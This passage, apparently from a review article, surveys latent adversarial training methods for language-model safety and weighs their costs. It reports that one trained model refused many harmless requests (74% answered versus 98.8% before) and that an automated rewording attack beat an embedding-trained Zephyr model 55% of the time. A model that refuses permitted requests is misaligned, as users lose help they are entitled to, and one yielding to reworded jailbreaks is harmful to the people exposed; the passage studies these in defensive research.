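Several newer methods try to reduce the data or computation this training needs. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely damage a model's usefulness. The paper trains on statements about personality traits instead and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. In a related method, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the search pushes the model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, and training teaches it to disagree. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense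 and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) saves computation in both the attack and the weight updates.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) drops the search and adds random changes to selected hidden layers for 20 training steps. It then blends the trained model with the original to protect its general abilities. Casper and colleagues had used random changes as a control, and in their image experiments searched perturbations always gave the best trade-offs. The advantage was less consistent for text classification.

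### Is it worth doing without a proof?

Developers who will release a model anyway have good reason to use this training, because no verifier can currently replace it and blocking more attacks is useful even if some still succeed. Searching among activations may also expose failures that no known prompt triggers.

Adversarial training often makes a language model less helpful. A model trained with MixAT answered 74% of the harmless requests in the test, compared with 98.8% before training. Narrow tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The embedding-trained Zephyr model resisted every direct harmful request, but one automated rewording attack succeeded 55% of the time.

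Robustness claims for these models should therefore be based on tests against varied attacks not used in training, including attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a low attack success rate is not enough, and safety also requires measures beyond training, such as limits on what the model can do.
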